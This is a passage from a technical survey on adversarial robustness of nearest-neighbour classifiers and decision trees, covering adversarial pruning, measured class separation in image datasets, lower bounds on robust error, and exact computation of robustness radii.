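Their guarantee covers inputs for which the Bayes classifier predicts the same label, by a clear margin, everywhere within slightly more than r. The rule therefore converges to robustness where the Bayes classifier is robust, but robustness is not always most valuable there. On the negative strip from 0.35 to 0.65, with r = 0.1, the rule protects the middle of the strip, and its astuteness at radius 0.1 tends to 0.6. Adversarial pruning deletes the strip and reaches 0.7. On the oscillating labels, there are no protected points for large n, so the guarantee covers no inputs and the rule keeps the largest separated subset.

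The guaranteed radius is also too large by a factor of about two. Wang and colleagues state it as r − 2τ for inputs that have a protected training point within τ. But their pruning rule keeps differently labelled points only r apart, not 2r, so the midpoint argument gives r/2 − τ. Suppose positive training points fill the line from −1 to 0 and slightly denser negatives fill it from 0 to 1. With r = 0.2, the rule keeps all the negatives and deletes the positives above −0.2, which puts the 1-NN boundary at −0.1. A positive input at −0.21 is only 0.11 from the boundary, although the theorem guarantees at least 0.18. Running the rule with 2r in place of r restores a radius of about r, but only for inputs twice as far from the boundary.

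### The choice of r and the loss of small groups

If the adversary's strength is known, r should be at least that strength plus a little for the slack γ. In practice, researchers often tune r. Wang and colleagues chose the radius that gave the highest validation accuracy under the strongest attack in each experiment. Yang and colleagues used r = 0.3 for all nine of their datasets, with features scaled to [0, 1], because it balanced robustness and accuracy. For four of these datasets, the table gives the percentage of training points that pruning kept at three settings of r, followed by the ordinary accuracy of 1-NN on 200 test examples. Halfmoon is a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents.

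| Dataset | No pruning | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100%, 95.0% | 100%, 95.0% | 98%, 95.0% | 95%, 96.5% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 100%, 97.5% | 99.98%, 97.5% | 86%, 96.5% | 52%, 81.0% |
| T-shirts and shirts | 100%, 80.0% | 96%, 82.0% | 61%, 76.5% | 50%, 49.5% |
| Halfmoon | 100%, 92.0% | 85%, 91.5% | 57%, 84.0% | 50%, 48.0% |

In the last two rows, pruning with r = 0.5 leaves only one class, so the classifier always predicts that class and its perfect robustness is worthless. The same radius does no harm on the breast cancer data, so no single radius suits every dataset.

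Pruning at several radii is informative even before any training. By the second step of the consistency proof, with probability at least 1 − δ,

A*_r ≤ m/n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

If pruning 10,000 random examples leaves 8,000, then with 95% confidence no classifier has an astuteness above 81.2% at that radius. This bound holds in any dimension, provided that pruning deletes as few points as possible. The best achievable astuteness may be lower, and in high dimensions it may be far lower, because a small sample contains few close pairs.

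A total like this also doesn't show which examples the classifier gets wrong. In the two-interval example with an extra cluster of positives at 1.1, suppose the cluster makes up 5% of the data and the rest is split evenly between the intervals. At r = 0.1, every point in the cluster is joined to all the negatives from 0.9 to 1, which are 9.5% of the data. Pruning deletes the cluster because it is smaller, and 1-NN then mislabels every new example from it. Accuracy and astuteness at radius 0.1 are both about 95% overall, but 0% on the cluster. Without pruning, 1-NN labels the cluster correctly. At r = 0.1, pruning keeps the cluster only if it has more than about 9% of the data. With 5%, pruning keeps it if r is below about 0.076, because the negatives within 2r of it are then the smaller group and are deleted instead.

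The r-optimal classifier does the same, so this is not a fault of the algorithm. It maximises a total, so it gives up a small group whenever more examples of the other class lie within 2r of it. Avoiding this requires a different target. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri made this objection to the r-optimal classifier in 2021, when they proposed robust regions that adapt to the distance between classes. They also report that Sadia Chowdhury and Ruth Urner independently proposed a similar target, the margin canonical Bayes classifier. With such a target, the cluster keeps its label but is protected only to a distance of 0.05, about halfway to the nearest negatives.

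### Metrics that cannot tell near from far

Pruning does not work well on binary features under ℓ∞ because any two different inputs are at distance 1. For r below 0.5, pruning joins only identical inputs with different labels. At r = 0.5, it joins every positive to every negative and has to delete the whole smaller class. Yang and colleagues therefore first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the binary features with a smaller number of continuous ones. Robustness then refers to changes in the new features, and a change of a given size in these may correspond to a much larger or smaller one in the original data.

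If an adversary can produce only binary inputs, pruning at r = 0.5 is also unnecessary, because no other valid input is within reach. The midpoint argument fails because no input lies halfway between two binary ones. This is a gap in the theorem of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, which they state for general metric spaces. In a space of two points at distance 1, for example, 10% of the examples could be at the first point, all positive, and 90% at the second, all negative. At r = 0.5 the adversary can't move anything, so the best astuteness is 1, but pruning deletes the positives and lowers the astuteness to 0.9. The problem does not arise in ordinary Euclidean or ℓ∞ space, where midpoints exist.

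The theorem also assumes that the adversary, the pruning step and the classifier all use the same metric. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the adversary and the pruning step use ℓ∞, but the nearest-neighbour classifiers use Euclidean distance. With 25 features, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can have a Euclidean length of up to 5r. Two kept points just over 2r apart can differ in only one feature, and an adversary who also changes the other 24 may reach the Voronoi cell of some other point. The guarantee therefore does not apply to these classifiers, even on their own training points.

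### A sample size for pruned 1-NN

The consistency theorem gives no rate. Its proof contains one explicit sample size, of order s·2^(2s)·log(1/δ)/τ² for s balls and an error of τ, but this is impractically large even for s = 100. Standard concentration inequalities reduce it to order (s + log(1/δ))/τ². For 1-NN, we can use this smaller sample size to turn the proof into a usable bound.

Let the inputs lie in the unit cube with the ℓ∞ distance, and divide the cube into N = ⌈1/(r − ε)⌉ᵈ equal cells, which are at most r − ε wide. Suppose a new input x shares a cell with a kept positive point. After a perturbation of size ε, x is still within r of that point. Every kept negative point is more than 2r from the kept positive point, so it is more than r from the perturbed input. 1-NN therefore predicts +1, which is correct if x is positive.

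Each cell thus has one of three states, according to whether its kept points are positive, negative or absent. There are at most 3ᴺ combinations. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them and to the r-optimal classifier, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the astuteness of pruned 1-NN at radius ε is at least

A*_r − √( (N ln 3 + ln(2/δ))/2n ) − √( ln(2/δ)/2n ).

The bound holds for every distribution on the cube, with any amount of overlap or label noise. In two dimensions, with r = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, there are 400 cells. About 106,000 examples are then enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an astuteness within 5 percentage points of the best possible, and 2.6 million are enough for 1 point. For separated classes, the cell argument needs only about 76,000 examples for 1 point at the same confidence, mainly because the error there shrinks like 1/n, while in this bound it shrinks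 like 1/√n, up to logarithms. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension.

Published convergence rates are for methods other than adversarial pruning. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) notes that earlier work on robust nonparametric classifiers had not established an optimal rate. Zhang and colleagues later proved a lower bound for smooth label probabilities that applies to every learning algorithm, including pruned k-NN, but it is not known whether pruned k-NN attains it.

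## Measurements of separation in image datasets

The existence of a perfectly robust classifier and the sample sizes for 1-NN both depend on the classes being separated. In 2020, Yang and colleagues checked this for four image datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs sorted into nine classes). They used exact nearest-neighbour search to compute the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the closest training image of another class. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

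| Dataset | Usual ε | Train to train | Test to train | r/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In the last column, r is half the train-to-train distance. If the ratio is above 1, some classifier is correct and robust on all the training images. Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the perturbation radius, but they compare ε with the whole distance, and robustness requires a distance of 2ε. SVHN therefore exceeds the required distance by much less than their description suggests.

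Two of the datasets needed cleaning first. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, and another very close pair with one clearly wrong label. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images. They also removed three pairs of duplicates, labelled both cat and dog, and two very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes is 0 and neither dataset is separated at any radius. But the three images removed from SVHN are only 0.004% of its training set, so they hardly affect the best possible astuteness.

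*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the measurement and found almost the same values for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, the smallest train-to-train distance it reports is 0.067, barely more than the 0.062 needed for ε = 0.031. This figure presumably leaves out some duplicates, since *OCCAM* (2024) reports three duplicate images with different labels among 20,000 from CIFAR-100. *OCCAM* found none in CIFAR-10. There appears to be no re-measurement from 2025 or 2026.

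### What a smallest distance can show

The smallest distance between classes in a sample can only go down as the sample grows, so it may overstate the separation of the distribution. In the first section's small training set on the line, the closest points of different classes were at 0.10 and 0.52, which would give r = 0.21, although the true value is 0.125. Similarly, in all four image datasets, the test-to-train minimum is larger than the train-to-train minimum and comes from fewer pairs of images.

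In high dimensions, a sample can look separated even when the classes overlap completely. Suppose 50,000 images of random noise each have 3,072 pixel values, as CIFAR-10 images do, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each image labeled by a coin toss. The probability that two such images differ by at most 0.9 in every pixel value is 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so almost certainly no two of the 50,000 are that close. The sample therefore looks separated with r = 0.45, although no classifier can be right more than half the time on new images.

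Any finite set of distinct points is separated at some radius, however we label it. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters for real images by giving the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The smallest distance between images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125 within the training set, and from 0.220 to 0.098 between test and training images. Both are still above 0.062, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for the randomly labelled training set too, although no learning algorithm could predict the labels of new images better than chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that images of different classes are further apart than images of the same class. The minima support this, but the average distance between a training image and the nearest one with another label barely changes, from 0.479 with the true labels to 0.476 with random ones.

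Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about supports while their measurements are about particular images. They reply that even if the supports come close together, close pairs are too rare to show up in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those test sets should still be possible. The measurements partly support this. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.062 of a training image from another class, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of new images are that close. But this only concerns distances to 50,000 particular training images, and the noise images would pass the same test. Yang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a robust classifier exists for the whole distribution, and for this they explicitly assume that the data are representative of the supports.

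*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets the radius for testing a classifier against corrupted inputs to half the smallest distance between images from different classes in the dataset. This treats the sample minimum as a fixed property of the task, but collecting more images could shrink the radius and make the test easier.

### Optimal transport and the lowest possible robust error

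Yang and colleagues also point to estimates of the lowest robust error any classifier could have. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives such estimates for two equally common classes. Optimal transport pairs up the points of two distributions in the way that minimizes the average cost. Here a pair has cost 0 if the adversary can turn both images into the same one, and cost 1 otherwise. A classifier must fail on at least one image of every zero-cost pair. If C is the lowest average cost, the lowest possible robust error is exactly (1 − C)/2.

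For a sample with k images in each class, this is the matching problem that adversarial pruning solves. If the largest matching has M pairs, the lowest error on the sample is M/(2k), the fraction of points that pruning deletes.

Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Under ℓ∞, the lowest possible error for CIFAR-10 is zero until the radius ε reaches about 0.2. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it is zero at almost every radius below 0.5. At 0.5 the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the error jumps to 1/2.

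This result adds little independent evidence, because it comes from the same kind of pairwise distances, measured on fewer images. Zero error up to 0.2 means the closest images of the two classes were about 0.4 apart. With all ten classes and 50,000 images, Yang and colleagues found two images from different classes that were 0.212 apart. A lower bound of zero also doesn't rule out any error rate for the whole distribution.

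Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extend the method to more than two classes. This is harder because the adversary may be able to make any two of three differently labelled images identical, but not all three. A classifier with fixed predictions can then classify only one of them correctly under attack, whereas one that randomises its predictions can classify each correctly with probability 1/2. Dai and colleagues therefore use a linear program to maximise the average probability of a correct answer under attack, with these probabilities summing to at most 1 for any group of differently labelled images that the adversary can make identical.

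Solving the full program for ten classes takes too much computation, so they compute bounds on its solution using the complete MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets and Euclidean distance. Conflicts between pairs of images matter most. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, adding 3 million three-way conflicts and 10 million four-way conflicts did not change the lower bound. At ε = 1 and ε = 2 the lowest possible error is zero, while the best provably robust networks they cite had errors of 60% and 80%. They conclude that robust training could improve a lot. But the optimal classifier in this comparison is chosen using every image on which it is evaluated, so part of the gap could come from the difficulty of learning from a sample.

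*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It puts the lowest possible robust error at 25.0% to 32.7% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though its radius for CIFAR-10 is 2/255, or about 0.008. At this radius, an adversary cannot perturb any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes into the same image, so the estimate must rest on assumptions about images outside the sample. The estimate starts from ordinary Bayes errors of 3.1% to 5.2%, which would be zero if the classes did not overlap.

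### Pixel distance and meaning

An adversary can use images that don't resemble those in the dataset. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits. Their algorithm altered each image using the closest training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, as a guide. They also edited some digits by hand. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label.

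When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of the digits and hand editing on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. If we count these altered digits as possible inputs, the classes are at most 0.3 apart, less than half the 0.737 measured on MNIST. So r is at most 0.15, which exceeds the usual ε of 0.1 only by a small margin. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255, about 0.098, reliably fooled human labellers. This would reduce r from 0.106 to at most 0.049, still above the usual ε of 0.031.

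Robustness at too large a radius is harmful because the classifier ignores changes that alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under perturbations of up to ε = 0.4. On 100 digits that their algorithm had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63%.

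MNIST itself may still be as separated as measured. Tramèr and colleagues note that its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits. The separation would then partly result from how the images were prepared. Because the pixels are nearly binary, most ℓ∞ distances in MNIST are close to 1, and the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of another class is 0.990.

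### Distance to the same class

Separation keeps training images of the wrong class away from a new image, but a local rule such as 1-NN also needs training images of the right class nearby, which separation doesn't provide. Park and colleagues make a similar objection and propose a second condition, that the two most distant images of a class be closer together than any two images of different classes. This condition is too strict, because 1-NN needs only the nearest training image of the same class to be close. The two intervals on the line violate the condition, since the negative class is 0.5 wide and the gap is only 0.25, yet 1-NN becomes robust on them.

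Suppose that CIFAR-10 really is separated with r = 0.106. By the covering condition, 1-NN is then guaranteed to withstand ε = 0.031 on any image that has a training image of its own class within

2 × (0.106 − 0.031) = 0.150.

To ensure this for nearly all images, the cube bound divides each of the 3,072 axes into seven pieces and gives a sample size of 37 × 7^3072, or about 10^2598. The true requirement is surely smaller, because photographs fill only a small part of the cube. A more useful measure is how often any of the 50,000 actual training images lies within 0.150 of a test image of the same class.

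Nobody seems to have published average distances to the nearest training image of the same class, but other measurements give a lower bound for CIFAR-10. With random labels, the average ℓ∞ distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label is 0.475. The nearest training image overall has a different random label 90% of the time, and no distance exceeds 1. If D is the average distance to the nearest training image, then 0.475 ≤ 0.9D + 0.1, so D is at least 0.417. The nearest training image of the same class is on average at least that far away, which is well beyond 0.150.

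A measurement made for another purpose supports the same conclusion. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) gives the average squared distance per pixel value from held-out CIFAR-10 images to their nearest training images. Rescaled to pixel values between 0 and 1, this average is 0.032, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.18 per value. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference, so it must be at least as large as the typical one.

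These are averages, so some images could still be close enough. Park and colleagues tested 1-NN with ℓ∞ distance on unperturbed images, and their results can be used to bound how many are. Their table lists the results as accuracies of 21% for MNIST, 82% for CIFAR-10 and 95% for CIFAR-100, but their text describes the error rates as high. The numbers make much more sense as error rates, since MNIST is by far the easiest of the three datasets.

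If that reading is correct, 1-NN mislabels 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images without any attack. Each mislabelled image is at least as close to a training image of another class as to any training image of its own class. Every test image is at least 0.220 from all training images of other classes, so the mislabelled images are also at least 0.220 from all training images of their own class. At most 18% of the test images can therefore satisfy the covering condition.

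The limit of 0.150 is a worst case, and most images are much further from other classes than the minimum. 1-NN is robust at ε = 0.031 on an individual image if the nearest training image of its own class is more than 0.062 closer than the nearest one of any other class. The 82% don't meet this condition either, because their nearest training image belongs to another class.

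## Experiments with exactly computed robustness

When an attack on a neural network fails, a stronger one might still succeed, so attacks give only an upper bound on the robustness radius. Verification methods give a lower bound, but it is often far below the upper bound. For 1-NN and single decision trees, experimenters can compute the radius exactly.

### One small optimisation problem per cell

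These classifiers predict a single label in each of their convex cells, so the closest adversarial example to an input x is the closest point of any cell with a different label. Yang and colleagues find it by solving a convex program for each such cell. Under ℓ∞ this is a linear program that minimizes t over points z in the cell, where no coordinate of z may differ from that of x by more than t. The smallest t over these cells is the robustness radius. With s cells, each described by at most m inequalities in d dimensions, the total time is s times a polynomial in m and d. The cells of a decision tree are boxes, and the ℓ∞ distance from x to a box can be computed directly as the largest amount by which any coordinate of x lies outside it.

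For nearest neighbours, the cells are convex polyhedra only if the classifier uses Euclidean distance, but the adversary can use a different metric. Robustness can therefore still be computed exactly in these experiments, which combine Euclidean neighbours with ℓ∞ attacks, although the pruning theorem does not cover this combination.

Moving x straight towards a training point of another class can miss the closest adversarial example. Suppose x is at (0, 0), the only training point of its own class is at (3, 0), and the only one of the other class is at (0, 4). Moving straight towards (0, 4) changes the 1-NN label after a distance of 0.875, but the shortest route has length 0.7 and leads partly away from (3, 0). *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the distance found by moving straight towards a training point can exceed the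 shortest distance by an arbitrarily large factor.

When Yang and colleagues attacked ordinary 1-NN classifiers on nine small datasets, even the best of three earlier attacks overstated robustness, giving a mean radius 1.2 to 2.8 times the true one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also make the exact computation much faster for 1-NN. They solve one quadratic program for each training point x_j of another class, which finds the smallest move that brings the input z at least as close to x_j as to every training point of its own class. To get there, the adversary has to cross the hyperplane halfway between x_j and each own-class point x_i. The distance from z to that hyperplane is

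( ‖z − x_j‖² − ‖z − x_i‖² ) / ( 2‖x_j − x_i‖ ),

or 0 if z is already closer to x_j. The largest of these distances over all x_i is a lower bound on the cost of reaching x_j, and the smallest such bound over all x_j is a lower bound on the robustness radius. In the example with three points it is (16 − 9)/10 = 0.7, which is exact because there is only one hyperplane to cross.

The bound also reduces computation, because the algorithm can skip any x_j whose bound exceeds the distance of an adversarial example it has already found. On MNIST, each test image has about 54,000 training images of other classes, but the algorithm solves only 2.5 quadratic programs on average. For 100 correctly classified digits, the mean Euclidean radius was 1.49. The lower bound gave 1.37, and moving towards a nearby training image of another class gave 1.85.

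### More neighbours or more trees

For k-NN with k above 1, there are too many cells to check. With 2,000 training points and k = 3, there can be 1.3 billion cells, each defined by up to 5,991 inequalities. In an ensemble of trees, every combination of one leaf per tree is a potential cell, so 100 trees with 32 leaves each can have up to 10¹⁵⁰ cells. Most of these are empty, but finding the closest adversarial example for a tree ensemble is still NP-hard in general.

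Yang and colleagues therefore search only the cells that contain the nearest differently labelled training points, 50 cells for 3-NN and 100 for random forests (ensembles of randomised decision trees). They argue that every point found this way is an adversarial example because its cell contains a differently labelled training point. This is true for 1-NN, but in 3-NN a training point's neighbours can outvote it, so the search has to check the prediction in each cell.

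A skipped cell may contain a closer adversarial example, so the result is again only an upper bound. For 1-NN, where the exact answer is known, the approximate mean radius was at most about 4% too large. For random forests, the error can be much larger. On a set of Australian credit applications, the approximate mean radius was 0.446, while an attack that only queries the classifier found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.364.

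The lower bound of Wang, Liu and colleagues extends to k-NN with two classes and odd k. To change the vote, the adversary needs (k + 1)/2 points of the other class among the k nearest, but up to (k − 1)/2 points of the original class may remain closer. For each x_j, the bound therefore takes the ((k + 1)/2)-th largest distance to a hyperplane instead of the largest. It then takes the ((k + 1)/2)-th smallest of these values over all x_j.

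On handwritten 0s and 8s, this bound and the best attack put the mean Euclidean radius between 2.27 and 2.49 for k = 1, and between 2.18 and 3.79 for k = 9. The second range contains the first, so these measurements do not determine whether using more neighbours makes the classifier more or less robust.

In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) search outwards from the input instead. For k-NN, a cell contains all inputs that have the same k nearest training points.

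1. Start in the cell that contains x and list its walls by their distance from x.
2. Take the closest wall on the list and enter the cell behind it.
3. If this cell has a different label, stop. The distance to the wall is the robustness radius.
4. Otherwise, add the new cell's walls to the list and return to step 2.

The result is exact because a straight line from x to the closest adversarial example crosses only walls that are no farther from x than that example, so the algorithm reaches all of them before any more distant wall. If it has to stop early, the distance from x to the last wall it took from the list is a lower bound on the robustness at x, and the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far is an upper bound.

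Most of the computation goes into finding the walls between cells. Two neighbouring cells differ in exactly one of their k training points, and Sitawarin and colleagues prove that the new point must neighbour one of the first cell's k points in the ordinary 1-NN diagram. In high dimensions even these neighbours are slow to compute, so the practical version considers only a fixed number of training points close to each of the k points and may miss some walls. For k = 3, 5 and 7, it found closer adversarial examples than the other attacks in most experiments, with mean distances up to 25% smaller than those of the next best attack, but it took longer. The advantage was greatest when the classes were mixed together. The 3-NN radii that Yang and colleagues report may therefore be somewhat too large, especially without pruning.

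### The Half Moons simulation

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri used exact attacks to check their limit theorems on synthetic data, two interlocking crescents in the plane. They compared 1-NN, which they had proved becomes robust, with the histogram, for which they had no such guarantee. The attacks used ℓ∞ distance, under which a histogram cell of side s contains an adversarial example if and only if its label is wrong and its centre is within s/2 + ε of the input.

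| Data | Attack radius | 1-NN astuteness tends to | Histogram astuteness tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, separated at r = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.08, pruned at r = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The histogram's limit of 0.5 comes from its default label. Without noise, the crescents are curves with no thickness, so as the cells shrink, every input ends up right beside empty cells. The histogram labels empty cells −1 by default, which leaves every positive input open to attack and protects the negative ones. More training data can therefore make the histogram less robust.

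Noise spreads the points around each curve and fills some of these cells, which is probably why the histogram does better on the noisy data.

In the noisy case, the theory predicts that pruned 1-NN approaches the best possible astuteness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri do not give the best value for this distribution, so a limit of 0.8 doesn't confirm the prediction. The share of training points left after pruning would have given an upper limit for comparison.

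### Pruning on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues tested adversarial pruning on nine two-class tasks, with 2 to 54 features scaled to [0, 1]. They reduced the image data to 25 features by PCA and pruned every training set at r = 0.3. For 1-NN, they computed the exact ℓ∞ robustness radius of each of 100 correctly classified test inputs. Their main score is the mean radius after pruning divided by the mean radius before. This score does not account for accuracy, which they report in an appendix and the table includes.

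| Dataset | Mean radius before | Mean radius after | Ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.151 | 0.249 | 1.65 | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Breast cancer | 0.137 | 0.193 | 1.41 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Forest cover | 0.066 | 0.289 | 4.38 | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.164 | 4.69 | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.029 | 0.075 | 2.59 | 80.0% | 76.5% |
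| Dresses and sandals | 0.075 | 0.089 | 1.19 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.278 | 3.09 | 100% | 75.0% |
| Halfmoon | 0.058 | 0.161 | 2.78 | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.070 | 0.097 | 1.39 | 97.5% | 96.5% |

Pruning increased the mean radius on every dataset, but the largest gain, on the diabetes data, is misleading. After pruning, 1-NN has an accuracy of 66.0% on that data. When Yang and colleagues pruned the same data at r = 0.5, 3-NN predicted one label for every input and also had an accuracy of 66.0%. A constant classifier would therefore be as accurate as the pruned 1-NN and have no adversarial examples.

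On Fourclass, a synthetic dataset with two features, pruning lowers the accuracy of 1-NN by 25 percentage points. This loss also affects the robustness score, because Yang and colleagues draw the 100 inputs separately for each classifier from those it classifies correctly. Before pruning, 1-NN is correct on all 200 test inputs, including those near the boundary. After pruning, it mislabels 50 of them, so they can no longer be drawn. If we give every misclassified input a radius of 0, the ratio for Fourclass falls from 3.09 to 2.3. The smallest ratio, for dresses and sandals, falls only from 1.19 to 1.16, so pruning still improves the score on all nine datasets.

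The paper's graphs of accuracy against attack strength have the same problem. They use only inputs that each classifier labels correctly without an attack, so every curve starts at 100%.

A smaller pruning radius sometimes gives a better compromise between robustness and accuracy. On Halfmoon, r = 0.1 multiplies the mean radius by 2.60 with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the other eight datasets it increases the mean radius by at most 19%.

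On the three image tasks, the mean radius stays below 0.1 even though pruning leaves differently labelled training points more than 0.6 apart. One likely reason is that pruning uses ℓ∞ distance, while neighbours are determined by Euclidean distance. Another is that 7,000 to 11,000 training points are few for 25 dimensions.

### Other defences for nearest neighbours

Yang and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They attacked each training point once, limited the perturbations to 0.3, and added the perturbed copies to the training set with their original labels. This reduced the mean radius of 1-NN on eight of the nine datasets, by up to 39%, and increased it by 5% on Halfmoon. The radius may have fallen because each copy lies just across the boundary from its original. Copies of positive points would then be beside negative points, and vice versa, so the new 1-NN boundary would have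 to pass between points that are even closer together.

The modified 1-NN rule by Wang and colleagues, which protects confidently labelled points from deletion, scored the same as adversarial pruning on four datasets and lower on the other five. The equal scores suggest that the rule protected no points on those four, in which case both methods can keep the same training set. On T-shirts and shirts, the rule multiplied the radius by 1.93, compared with 2.59 for adversarial pruning. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the methods' different targets.

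The experiments are small. The largest training set has 13,007 examples. With 200 test inputs, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the changes on the Australian credit and breast cancer data could easily be due to chance. Every task has only two classes, which leaves untested the greedy pruning that tasks with more classes would need.

The exact computation also works on larger problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues applied it to 1-NN on the full MNIST training set, with ten classes and all 784 pixels. But pruning in ℓ∞ needs PCA on such images, so the radii for the image tasks don't show how much an adversary would have to change the pixels.

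### Decision trees

For trees, Yang and colleagues compared pruning with robust splitting, a method from *Robust decision trees against adversarial examples* (2019). Robust splitting chooses each threshold by how well it would separate the training points after an adversary had moved those near the threshold, whereas ordinary training uses the points' original positions.

For single trees, where the radii are exact, pruning scored higher on six datasets and robust splitting on three. Some differences were large. On handwritten 1s and 7s, robust splitting multiplied the mean radius by 3.97, compared with 1.32 for pruning, while on Fourclass pruning multiplied it by 3.04 and robust splitting by 1.23. Adversarial training, which harmed nearest neighbours, increased the radius of single trees on six of the nine datasets.

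For random forests, pruning scored higher on seven datasets, but the radii come from the approximate attack. Each score is a ratio of two upper bounds, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

Pruned trees can also lose a lot of accuracy. On Halfmoon, a single tree drops from 95.0% to 67.0%, while 1-NN drops only to 84.0%. The appendix does not give the accuracy of trees trained with robust splitting, so the two methods can be compared on robustness but not on accuracy.

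No theorem shows that pruning makes an ordinary tree robust. For example, on the cube with randomly labelled corners, pruning at a moderate radius deletes nothing. A standard training algorithm would then split once on the tiny last coordinate and stop, producing a tree as fragile as the linear rule based on that coordinate.

A robust tree exists for any r-separated data in the unit cube, at least for attacks slightly weaker than r. It can give each of the N small cells from the sample-size bounds its own leaf, but that can require too many leaves. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, study how large a tree has to be under ℓ∞ separation, because smaller trees are easier to interpret. They prove upper and lower bounds on the size for r-separated data, and a tighter bound for data that a hyperplane separates.

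Separation alone does not guarantee a small tree. For example, the inputs could be all vectors of d zeros and ones, each labeled by whether its number of ones is even or odd. Any two different inputs are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the classes are as far apart as they can be in the unit cube. But changing any single coordinate changes the label, so every path through an accurate tree has to test all d coordinates. The tree therefore needs 2ᵈ leaves, which is more than a million for d = 20.

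This cannot happen when a hyperplane separates the classes by a clear margin. Suppose the features lie between −1 and 1, and some weights whose absolute values add up to 1 satisfy

y·(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d) ≥ γ

for every example (x, y), where the margin γ is positive. Averaging over the examples shows that for at least one feature xⱼ, the average of y·xⱼ is at least γ in absolute value. That feature says something about the label on its own. The same is true of any subset of the examples, so a tree can find a useful feature at every split. With the even-odd labels, no single feature says anything about the label until the tree has tested all the others.

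Moshkovitz and colleagues also give a training algorithm with guarantees for accuracy, robustness and interpretability. They describe it as the first such algorithm for decision trees. In their experiments, it produced trees that were robust, interpretable and highly accurate.

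## Nearest neighbours and neural networks on the same data

The exact robustness radii allow comparisons among local rules. Testing whether these rules are more robust than neural networks requires equally strong attacks on both, using the same data. Most attacks follow the gradient of a classifier's output, but 1-NN has no useful gradient because its label is constant within each Voronoi cell. An attack designed for networks can therefore fail on 1-NN even when an adversarial example is nearby.

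### Two comparisons

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with several networks, including an ordinary convolutional network and one that Aleksander Madry and co-authors had trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. For each test image, Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that caused an error. Some attacks only queried the classifier, some estimated a gradient from small changes to the input, and some reused adversarial examples made for another model.

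A more recent comparison, by Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, uses kernel machines instead of nearest neighbours. Like a kernel rule, a kernel machine adds up terms αᵢK(x, xᵢ) over the training points, but it learns the coefficients αᵢ instead of using the labels. In kernel ridge regression, the coefficients solve

(K + λI)α = y,

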